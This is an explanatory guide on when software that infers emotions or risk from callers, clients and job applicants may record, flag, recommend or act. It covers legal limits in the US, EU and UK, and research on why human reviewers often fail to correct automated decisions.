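In the US, the federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally bars private employers from testing applicants or employees with software sold as a lie detector. The act covers voice stress analyzers and similar devices used to judge honesty. California also requires most people and companies to get written consent before analyzing the stress in someone's voice to judge whether they are telling the truth, and this rule protects callers too.

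If the company analyzed transcripts instead of voices, the EU ban would no longer apply to its staff there, though software that evaluates workers would still be high-risk. In California, AB 1883 would still prohibit using the software on staff. The company would no longer have to give callers in the EU an emotion recognition notice, but the GDPR would still require it to explain how it uses their data. For applicants in the EU, the software would be high-risk instead of illegal.

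The company also has to separate the two voices on each call. If it analyzes the whole recording in the EU, it may infer its employees' emotions along with the callers', and the ban applies to the employees. Analyzing only the caller's side avoids that. If a manager then ranks employees by how angry their callers sound, the EU ban probably still doesn't apply, because the ranking doesn't involve inferring the employees' own emotions, but the software would be high-risk because it evaluates workers. The ranking may be illegal in California, where AB 1883 restricts tools used "on employees" to infer "an individual's" emotional state, and a court could decide that the individual includes the caller.

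## Deciding which judgments must stay with a person

The law rules out some uses of software that reads people, but for the rest a service has to decide how much to leave to the software. The service should list every step that changes what happens to the caller and judge each one separately, because software may be fit for one step of a call and unfit for another.

Dutch authorities have looked at automated risk checks in a similar way. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, ministers report that the country's data protection authority saw no need for a specific law on software that selects people for checks, provided that any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. That condition is easy to break. For example, a caller whom the software puts last in a queue has already suffered a consequence before anyone reviews her case.

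### Five arrangements

Each row of this table leaves more to the software than the row above it.

| Arrangement | Example on a crisis line |
|---|---|
| Do not build it | No software judges whether a caller is lying |
| It only records or transcribes | The counsellor gets a transcript |
| It points out cues | A note marks a ten-second pause before "I'm fine" |
| It recommends and a person decides | The software suggests a risk level, and the counsellor decides what to do |
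| It acts and a person monitors | The software moves a caller up the queue, and a supervisor can change the order |

To choose between them, the service answers six questions about each step.

1. Is the use lawful? If not, the service shouldn't build it, though a different design may be legal. A law that forbids software to infer emotions may still allow it to produce a transcript.

2. Is the inference valid for these people? The evidence has to come from people like the service's own clients. If the whole purpose depends on an inference that nobody has validated, such as dishonesty from a face, the service shouldn't build the system. If the software can detect a pause but not what the pause means, it should only point out the pause.

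3. How severe is each error, and can anyone undo it? The service should consider misses and false alarms separately. An unnecessary question does far less harm than an unnecessary police visit.

4. Can the affected person answer back in time? She has to know what the software concluded and be able to reach someone who can change the result before it harms her. An appeal that takes three weeks may help a job applicant if the post is still open, but it's useless to someone in crisis tonight.

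5. Does the decision need someone who can give reasons and bear responsibility? It does if it forces something on a person, or denies them something important because of what they are supposedly like. More accurate software wouldn't change this answer.

6. Is a competent reviewer available? The reviewer needs time and authority as well as skill. EDPS describes how the UK exams regulator used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how it used the algorithm.

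The answers limit what the software may do, and the strictest limit applies.

| What the answers show | The most the software may do |
|---|---|
| The use is unlawful, or its purpose depends on an unsupported inference | Nothing |
| Recording is lawful and useful, but the software can't detect cues reliably or may not interpret them | Record or transcribe |
| The software detects a cue reliably, but not what it means | Point out the cue |
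| The prediction is valid, but an error could do severe or lasting harm, the person can't answer in time, or someone has to give reasons | Recommend, with a competent person deciding |
| The prediction is valid, errors are mild and reversible, the person can answer in time, and nobody has to justify each decision | Act, with a person monitoring |

If the answers show that a reviewer is needed and none is available, the software must not make the decision instead. The service has to find someone, drop the step or replace it with a less harmful one.

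How staff work in practice matters more than the written procedure. If a crisis line's counsellors accept nearly every risk level the software assigns, the crisis line should answer the questions as if the software were acting alone, as EDPS recommends.

This procedure is biased towards caution. It works well for finding harm that software might do, but people using it can overlook the harm of leaving things as they are, for instance when callers give up because nobody answers. The service should compare every arrangement with what happens now, because software that makes mistakes in ordering a queue may still be better than answering callers in order of arrival.

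### Evidence for giving software more or less to do

A service can test software by running it on real cases and hiding the results from everyone until follow-up shows what was true. Before the software moves from pointing out cues to making recommendations, it should predict the chosen target better than staff do now, in each group the service sees.

Letting the software act alone requires evidence about the reviewers too. Suppose they overrule 200 of its 2,000 recommendations, and follow-up shows that they were right in 150 cases. They prevented 150 errors and introduced 50, so the service should keep the review. If they were right in only 90, they prevented 90 errors and introduced 110, so the review made the results slightly worse, assuming both kinds of error are equally harmful. The service could then give the reviewers better information or, where errors are mild, let the software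 act alone. A low rate of overruling isn't enough to justify removing the review, because reviewers who have stopped paying attention would also rarely overrule the software.

The service should give the software less to do if a random sample contains more missed cases than the service had agreed to accept, if one group gets much worse results, or if many appeals succeed. An updated model or a new group of clients is a reason to return to the earlier arrangement until someone has repeated the tests. A few serious errors can justify a pause, even if they are too few to estimate an error rate.

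The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds that a system shouldn't go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. This is a good rule for corrections but not for referrals, because software that refers half its cases to a counsellor when it can't judge them may be working as intended. The service should count corrections and referrals separately.

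### What published schemes leave out

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides an automated task into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. An older ten-level scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, runs from no computer help to a computer that acts without human input. At one level the computer acts only if a person approves (a human in the loop), and at the next it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time (a human on the loop).

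The four functions roughly match the arrangements above, from recording to acting, and they support the advice to split a use into steps. Under the model, designers also consider how automation affects the operator, how reliable it is and the consequences of its errors. But it is a general model of people working with machines, and it has no separate role for the person being judged. Unlike an aircraft, a caller can hide her plans and dispute what the software concluded about her. "Analyzing information" covers both measuring a pause and deciding that the caller is in despair. The second is a much bigger claim, and it can do harm even when a person takes every later step.

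The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, concentrates on the reviewer. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer:

- assesses the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- is able to influence that outcome;
- has the discretion and authority to change the decision;
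- has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- considers the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks remain automated. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement in its decisions.

These criteria are demanding, but a reviewer could meet all five while using a score that measures nothing. Training in a system's limits might reveal the problem, but the criteria don't require evidence that the inference is valid. The rules also apply only to significant decisions, those with legal or similarly serious effects, so they usually wouldn't cover a misleading cue on a therapist's screen. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that police work has separate rules.

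The guidance may change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still lists guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming, and according to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

The EDPS checklist covers more of the process around the reviewer, including appeals and a way to resolve disagreements. It also calls for more than one person to oversee high-stakes decisions independently. But EDPS states that it doesn't determine where the law requires human oversight, so a service still has to decide which steps need it. Standards bodies are also preparing guidance. ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* is meant for all types of organizations, and CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard, isn't specific to any sector. Because both are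 so general, neither can replace evidence about reading people.

### Ordering a crisis-line queue

Suppose a crisis text line asks everyone waiting what has happened and whether they are thinking of killing themselves now, and software uses the answers to set the order in which counsellors reply.

| Step | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone the same opening questions | Software acts | The texter speaks for herself, and can decline to answer |
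| Move a texter up the queue | Software acts, supervisor monitors | A false alarm usually costs the others a short delay |
| Assess the risk during the conversation | Software points out passages or recommends | The counsellor can ask her what she meant |
| Tell her she doesn't need help, or end the chat | A person decides | She may not try again |
| Call the police | A person decides | It forces something on her, and someone has to answer for it |

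Moving one person up a queue makes others wait longer. Suppose 20 people are waiting on a helpline, one of them is in danger, and a counsellor becomes free every three minutes. If counsellors answer in order of arrival, the person in danger waits about 32 minutes on average. If software with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% puts everyone it flags at the front, she waits about 10 minutes when it flags her and about 39 when it doesn't. Her average wait falls to about 17 minutes, but the software misses her in one case out of four, and she then waits longer than she would have without it.

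The line can limit this harm by answering every third texter in order of arrival, so that nobody keeps slipping back. It should also sample people near the end of the queue, and let anyone waiting send another message and have the software rank them again. It is reasonable for the software to set the order if these safeguards are in place, but otherwise a person should set it.

The software should never send anyone away. EDPS describes a symptom checker from Babylon Health that was part of a National Health Service program in England. In 2018, the health care regulator raised concerns that the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. A patient who gets a reassuring answer may stop looking for help, and then nobody can correct the mistake.

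In the UK, a supervisor who watches the queue and occasionally changes it wouldn't provide meaningful human involvement, since she doesn't judge each person's place. The order would probably count as a significant decision for some texters and not for others. The ICO advises applying the legal safeguards to everyone unless an organization can confidently tell the two groups apart. Suicide risk is also health data. Under the draft, a significant decision based on health data can be solely automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law makes the decision possible and there is a substantial public interest. A crisis line that relies on consent should keep a place in the ordinary queue for anyone who refuses.

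### When waiting for a person is dangerous

At three in the morning, a texter writes that she has just swallowed a bottle of pills, gives her address and stops replying. No counsellor will be free for twenty minutes, and the delay could kill her. EDPS cites a warning that combining people and software can produce the worst of both, with slow people holding up fast software.

The cost thresholds for acting can include this danger. Here *p* is again the chance of danger, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Let *h* be the chance that waiting for a reviewer makes help arrive too late. If the reviewer would then decide correctly, waiting has an expected cost of *phM*. If immediate action would prevent the harm, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting at once is cheaper when:

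*p* > *F* / (*F* + *hM*)

The table gives the threshold when a miss costs 100.

| Chance that waiting makes help too late | Interrupt a busy counsellor (*F* = 5) | Send the police (*F* = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 83% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% |
| 100% | 5% | 33% |

Urgency doesn't make a weak inference a good enough reason for drastic action. In the earlier crisis-line example, a flag meant a 13.6% chance of danger. Given these harms, that wouldn't justify sending the police even if waiting were certain to be fatal. It would justify interrupting a counsellor once the chance that help would come too late reached about a third.

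The texter's message is much stronger evidence than a voice score and might pass the threshold for calling the police, which is the best argument for letting software call them. But the estimates of the harms involved are guesses, the message could be a quotation or describe something that happened last year, and each automatic police visit may discourage other people from being honest. There is also usually a way to get help quickly without letting software decide.

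A protective step offers help that the person can ignore or refuse, while a coercive step imposes something on her or brings in people who can. Software can take protective steps at once: ask her directly whether she is in danger, show the emergency number, put her first in the queue, interrupt the counsellor whose conversation seems least urgent, and alert someone on call. It should contact a relative only if she has agreed to this in advance, because the relative could be the person she is afraid of.

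If nobody responds within, say, two minutes, the software can pass her exact words and her address to an ambulance dispatcher, who decides what to send based on those words rather than a "high risk" label. The line has to arrange this with the dispatch center beforehand, tell users about it and restrict it to statements that someone is dying or about to act. If the dispatch center automatically sends police with every ambulance, passing on the message amounts to calling the police, so the line needs its own reviewer on duty.

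A line that can arrange neither should tell people before they start typing that their message may go unread for some time, and show them where to get immediate help. The EDPS rule that more than one person should oversee a high-stakes decision needs an exception here as well. One counsellor should be able to call an ambulance for someone who has taken an overdose, but a second opinion makes sense before a police visit that can wait ten minutes.

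### Feedback to a therapist after a session

There is less urgency after a therapy session, and the client can usually correct a mistake the next week. With the client's consent, software can transcribe the session and report that the therapist spoke 60% of the time, or that the client changed the subject twice when her brother came up. The therapist can check these cues against the recording.

The AI shouldn't report that the client felt ashamed, an inference that is unreliable and, for licensed therapists in Illinois, illegal. A short questionnaire at the end of the session would be a better way to learn how she felt. The therapist could also ask the next week, "I noticed we moved away from your brother. Was that deliberate?" If the client says she was running out of time, the cue has done little harm.

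Some findings, such as a statement about suicide that the therapist missed, can't wait a week. The software should show the therapist that passage of the transcript immediately. The therapist then decides whether to phone the client, and the clinic needs someone to cover when the therapist is away.

The clinic should not let the feedback become a performance score. If a manager uses it to decide which therapists to keep, that is a new use that puts different people at risk, and the manager has to return to the legal question. In the EU, this use would probably make the software high-risk. The clinic should therefore let the software transcribe and point out cues to the therapist alone. Recommendations about treatment would need evidence that clients do better when therapists receive them.

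### Cues to a mediator during a session

A mediator has seconds to react, and a mistaken cue about one side can damage her neutrality before anyone corrects it.

| Step | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a live transcript | Software records | Both sides can correct it |
| Note that a party hasn't answered a question | Software points out the cue | The mediator can check the transcript and ask again |
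| Interpret a glance or a change of posture | Do not build it | Models often find meaning in movements that have none |
| Suggest trading the car for the furniture | Software recommends | Both sides can refuse |
| Stop the session because of suspected violence | The mediator decides, after speaking to the person in private | Stopping and continuing can both harm the victim |

The parties need to know that the software is running and what it can show the mediator. A party can't respond to an alert she doesn't know about, so a mediator who relies on a cue should turn it into a neutral prompt, such as "You haven't said what you think about the house," which gives her a chance to explain. Telling her "The system says you're uncomfortable" puts her on the defensive and may reveal to an abusive husband something she was hiding from him.

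The mediator should also compare how many alerts the software gives about each side. If it marks nine unanswered questions for the wife and two for the husband, it may be accurate, or it may handle her accent badly. Even nine accurate alerts could make the mediator press the wife much harder than the husband. The service could start by showing the cues only during breaks, when the mediator has time to check them.

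Before allowing live interpretations of body language, a mediation service would need evidence from real mediations that the interpretations match what the parties later say they meant. It should also compare sessions with and without the cues. Mediators' approval wouldn't be enough evidence, just as the coaches' approval of REsCUE wasn't.

### Rejecting a job applicant

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications. She chooses whom to interview, so the employer describes the software as decision support. But nobody has read the other 480 applications, and the software has in effect rejected those people.

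This mistake seems common. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 employers and concludes that many probably rely on solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, many of these employers had described their tools as decision support. They had volunteered to talk to the ICO, so the evidence doesn't show how common the practice is across the country. Checking 20 of the 480 rejections wouldn't solve the problem either, because the ICO expects employers that include human involvement to apply it consistently to every candidate at that stage.

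The work divides into steps that need different arrangements.

1. Software can arrange interviews and transcribe answers, provided that applicants can correct the transcript.

2. It can check a requirement that the employer has set in advance, such as a driving license. The ICO gives a similar example, in which software accepts or refuses types of payment card under a rule that a person has already made. An applicant still needs a quick way to point out that the software misread her license.

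3. If evidence shows that its scores predict performance, software can recommend scores for a work sample using a written guide. A recruiter then reads the sample and decides.

4. It shouldn't judge sincerity or enthusiasm from a face or voice. The inference lacks good evidence and may be illegal in the EU.

5. A person who has read the application should make any rejection that depends on judgment, and be able to explain it.

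Reading 480 applications for five minutes each would take 40 hours. An employer could reasonably object that this is a lot of work to reject people, and that tired recruiters aren't fair either. UK law may also let software reject applicants on its own if the employer provides safeguards, including ways to contest the decision and get a person involved. In the ICO's research, people were generally comfortable with automation for tasks such as filtering CVs, but warier of profiling such as online behavioral assessments.

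That supports automating checks of requirements that applicants can see and verify. It is a weaker argument for automating judgments of character, because an applicant can't contest a low score for "drive" without knowing what the software counted as drive, and the employer may have filled the job by the time she finds out. If nobody has time to read all the applications, the employer can set clearer requirements, ask for a short work sample or draw lots among qualified applicants. Better evidence about the scores could make the software's recommendations more useful, but a rejected applicant would still be entitled to reasons from someone with the authority to reconsider the decision.

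## Making human review change outcomes

A rejected applicant who asks a recruiter to reconsider gains little if the recruiter looks at the software's score and agrees with it. Laws and company policies often require a human reviewer, but the reviewer may add only the appearance of control.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, criticizes 41 such policies, more than half of them laws or bills. The policies rely on people to tell when an algorithm is wrong, but most of the research Green reviewed found that they can't. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several parts of the US often overruled risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the software had recommended releasing.

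Green concludes that requiring a human reviewer can do harm, because it makes a poor algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to frontline staff who had little control over it. Green proposes that an agency show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, then get public approval before using the algorithm.

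This is a good argument against assuming that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

### People, software and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*:

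*g* = *J*(*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two average scores, *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a correction for small samples that is close to 1. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

Combining people and AI beat either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer is a poor safeguard for judgments that people make badly. For example, someone who detects lies 54% of the time has little basis for knowing when lie-detection software is wrong.

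Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 420 papers) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

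Two recent medical studies fit this pattern. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before answering, and others answered first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease and could revise their answers after seeing a language model's answer and the sources it cited. The table adds two tasks from the 2024 review.

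| Task | Person alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Diagnosis, AI's analysis first | 75 | 87 | 85 |
| Diagnosis, clinician's answer first | 75 | 87 | 82 |
| Questions about skin disease | 71 | about 88 | 83 |

Everett and colleagues report 90% for AI alone in their summary but 87% in their results, and neither group of clinicians differed significantly from AI alone. The 88% for skin disease combines published figures for 192 of the 320 questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the physicians' scores.

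These results partly revise Green's argument. The software clearly helped the clinicians, but the studies give little sign that the clinicians improved on the software. Both studies used written cases in which the AI had all the relevant facts, an advantage it wouldn't have on a crisis line.

### How review fails

Automation bias can make people miss problems as well as follow wrong advice. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a psychologist may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a counsellor might stop asking about suicide because no prompt has appeared on her screen.

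Training in AI doesn't prevent people from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 14 points lower than the others after statistical adjustment.

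Reviewers also anchor on a score, meaning that their own judgment shifts towards it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

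One measure of anchoring is the weight a person gives to advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

*I* is the person's first estimate, *A* is the software's and *F* is the final one. If a counsellor puts the danger at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 40%, she has moved halfway to the software's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. That is sensible if the software is as accurate as she is and makes different mistakes, so anchoring does harm only when people give the software's estimate more weight than it deserves.

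Time pressure makes anchoring stronger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with software. The software's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger.

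Errors were much more common in these experiments than they would be in a good system. If software is wrong in one case out of 50, a reviewer may go through a whole shift without seeing a mistake. In laboratory studies of visual search, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, so reviewers may be less vigilant in a real service.

A second opinion is worth less when the same callers mislead both the software and the counsellor. Software can also repeat the reviewer's own judgment. In a sample from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it received them first, compared with 3% when it produced its output first. The clinician might take that agreement as confirmation.

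Fear of blame may discourage reviewers from overriding the software. A counsellor who wrongly rejects a "high risk" flag has to explain herself, whereas one who accepts a false flag can point to the software. The experiments above didn't measure this fear. But *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that hiring and banking professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override.

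Finally, reviewers may lose the skill that makes their review useful. HMP Global Learning Network reports a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using AI for other colonoscopies, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, as the researchers stress in Scimex's summary, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. A crisis line could have counsellors handle some calls without the software to keep them in practice and check whether their unaided judgment is getting worse.

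### Designing the reviewer's screen and job

The reviewer can record her own judgment before she sees the software's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this as one way to reduce over-reliance, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. But judging first doesn't always produce better decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, so deferring to it often helped.

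A service rarely knows in advance whether its software deserves that deference. At least until it has tested the software on its own clients, it should have reviewers judge before they see the software's output, because their first answers show what they would have decided alone. On a live call, the counsellor could press a button marked "worried", "not worried" or "can't tell". The software shouldn't receive her answer, because it may copy it.

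The screen can also show the counsellor a cue and the matching part of the recording instead of an emotion label, so that she can check the cue herself. REsCUE did this with images of posture. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to verify, and can increase it when they don't. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

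Supporting evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases in which a physician had been right and the software was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the software in the cited sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. A counsellor who sees three highlighted passages where a voice trembles might likewise accept a wrong "high risk" rating. The screen should therefore also link to passages that suggest lower risk and let her play what came before and after.

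*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to AI that reads behavior. The software underlines descriptions of possible autistic behavior in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. The 21 clinicians were right in 57% of cases with the software's help and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training got every case wrong, but the published percentages imply only four such decisions. The clinicians saw the underlined descriptions and the suggested diagnosis together, so the study can't show whether underlining alone would be safer.

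Stating uncertainty about a particular case looks more promising than a general warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9.

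But the researchers had planted the errors, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. If all the models make the same mistake about a caller, the light will be green.

General warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, they reduced the bias people picked up from an AI in an invented medical task. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that relying on one of their systems could lead them to discriminate, but participants still followed it as often as the fair one.

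If only a rejection needs a written reason, accepting the output is easier. The service can require a reason for either decision, and the reason can be required to mention something specific to the case, such as "she said she has pills beside her". "I agree with the system" wouldn't count. California's SB 947 will require something similar when a person corroborates a dismissal. None of the experiments above tested this rule. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for the 2,750 flags in the earlier crisis-line example would take about 23 hours.

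The service should therefore set the caseload by how long a careful review takes. If each of those flags needs four minutes, the reviews take 183 hours. A line with only 120 hours available would have to review each flag in about two and a half minutes, so it should find more reviewers or send them fewer cases. The EDPS's TechDispatch (2025) on human oversight also calls for sufficient time for review, and says organizations shouldn't use reviewers as a fallback to take responsibility when a system fails.

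Reviewers also need the authority to stop the process. A counsellor may notice that the software keeps flagging callers with a particular accent. She can reject each of those flags, but the next shift will get more of them. She should be able to suspend that type of flag immediately, and a named manager should have to investigate. The service should promise in writing not to punish reviewers for a reasonable override or pause that turns out to be mistaken. No experiment above measured the effect of this authority, so the argument for it is based on how such errors spread.

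### When reviewers add bias of their own

Giving reviewers more power could make decisions less fair. Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations from a system that favored men and Germans, and others received them from a system that ignored gender and nationality. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode fair recommendations to suit that preference.

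Reviewers who show no bias on their own can still pass on the software's. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose applicants for interviews. Without AI, they chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates. When a simulated AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90% of the time. The applicants were about equally qualified, so participants had little else to base a choice on, and a recommendation might matter less when applicants differ more. Selection of applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes rose by 13% when participants took a test of unconscious associations before choosing.

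Removing the reviewer would eliminate the reviewer's bias but leave the software's bias unchecked. A service should compare how often reviewers overrule the same score for different groups. If reviewers dismiss a score of 40% twice as often for men as for women, the service should check whether follow-up supports the difference.

### A pilot with an independent outcome

Before relying on review, a service should compare the accuracy of the person alone, the software alone and both together. The correct answers can't come from the person or the software, because whichever supplied them would seem to make no mistakes. A crisis line could pilot this comparison as follows.

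1. Choose the outcome and the cost of each kind of error in advance. The outcome could be the caller's answers in a structured interview soon after the call, with a clinician who hasn't seen the software's score or the counsellor's judgment. The clinician asks how the caller felt and what she intended during the call, since the counsellor may have helped her by then.

2. Run the software silently on calls from people who have agreed to take part.

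3. Have one reviewer judge each recording alone and a different reviewer judge it with the software. Assign the recordings at random, give both reviewers the same background information and keep to the pace of a normal shift.

4. Ask the reviewers working alone to take a second look before they finish. Chanda and colleagues had no such comparison, so some of their 12-point improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

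5. Count missed cases and false alarms separately, for each group of callers.

Reviewers working from recordings can't ask the caller anything, which removes a counsellor's main advantage over the software. The line should therefore run a second stage on live calls if the first results are good enough, randomly assigning each call to a counsellor with or without the software. The software can score every call in the background for comparison.

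A small pilot can easily mislead. Let *c* be the number of the software's errors that review corrected, *h* the number of correct outputs that review made wrong, and *n* the number of cases. The change in accuracy, with its 95% range, is approximately:

(*c* − *h*)/*n* ± 1.96 √[*c* + *h* − (*c* − *h*)²/*n*] / *n*

If reviewers correct 60 errors in 1,000 cases and introduce 40, accuracy improves by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error that runs from almost 0 to 4. The true margin is wider because each reviewer judges many cases, so a few careless reviewers can shift the total. It would take a larger pilot to show whether the review was worth its cost.

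| Result of the pilot | What the service should do |
|---|---|
| Both together do better than either alone | Keep the review and continue testing it |
| Both together do better than the person but worse than the software | Find out which overrides are mistaken, and try giving the person and the software separate parts of the task |
| Both together do no better than the person alone | Do without the software |
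| No arrangement meets the agreed limit on errors | Drop this step or replace it with something less harmful |

The second result doesn't always justify removing the reviewer, because the law may require one or someone may have to give reasons. But the service can no longer cite the reviewer as protection against the software's errors. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight that fails to prevent harm when tested.

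### Override rates and planted cases

Many services can use a simpler measure, the share of outputs that reviewers reject. Some official guidance treats a very low rate as a sign that nobody is really reviewing. However, Green points out that a high rate does not prove that the review is good, because people often override correct outputs. In 219 decisions in the skin disease study, either the physician's first answer or the software's was right, but not both. Physicians rejected the software's answer in 92 of these, including 61 in which the software was right.

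Two other rates are more useful.

- Correct advice accepted: of the cases where the reviewer was wrong and the software was right, the share in which she adopted its answer. For the physicians, this was 110 of 171, or 64%.
- Wrong advice resisted: of the cases where the reviewer was right and the software was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer. For the physicians, this was 31 of 48, or 65%.

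A service can calculate these figures only if it records the reviewer's first judgment and later learns the truth. Crisis lines often don't learn the truth.

Planted test cases avoid this problem. The service takes old recordings with a known outcome, adds a correct or incorrect software output to each, and mixes them into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% range of about 68% to 88%. Airports have long tested X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags.

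Some of the planted outputs must be correct, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The planted outputs should also include mistakes the software has made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Staff should know that the service uses test cases, but not which cases they are. The test cases should go in the queue of recordings for later review, never among live calls, where a fake call could delay a real one.

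Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, so it may keep reviewers alert as well as measure their alertness. Telling reviewers how they did may not be enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A service should test reviewers again after giving them feedback.

### Checks while the system is running

A pilot tests one version of the software with one group of reviewers and one set of clients. If any of these changes, the results may no longer apply.

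| What to check | How to check it | When to suspend the system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by group | Follow up a random sample, including people the software didn't flag | Misses in any group exceed the agreed limit |
| Appeals | Have someone new decide the case before seeing the score | Successful appeals reveal a repeated error that staff can't correct |
| Model updates | Run the old and new versions on the same recordings | The vendor changes the model without telling the service |
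| Vigilance | Plant test cases | Reviewers catch far fewer errors than they did in the pilot |
| Notice and consent | Ask a sample of callers what they understood | The service has analyzed people without the required notice or consent |

Appeals reveal only some errors. A caller who waited too long may never learn that software set the order, and someone in crisis may not have the energy to complain. Few appeals could mean that the system works well or that nobody knows how to appeal. The service should tell people what the software contributed to the decision and accept appeals by phone or text, without a form.

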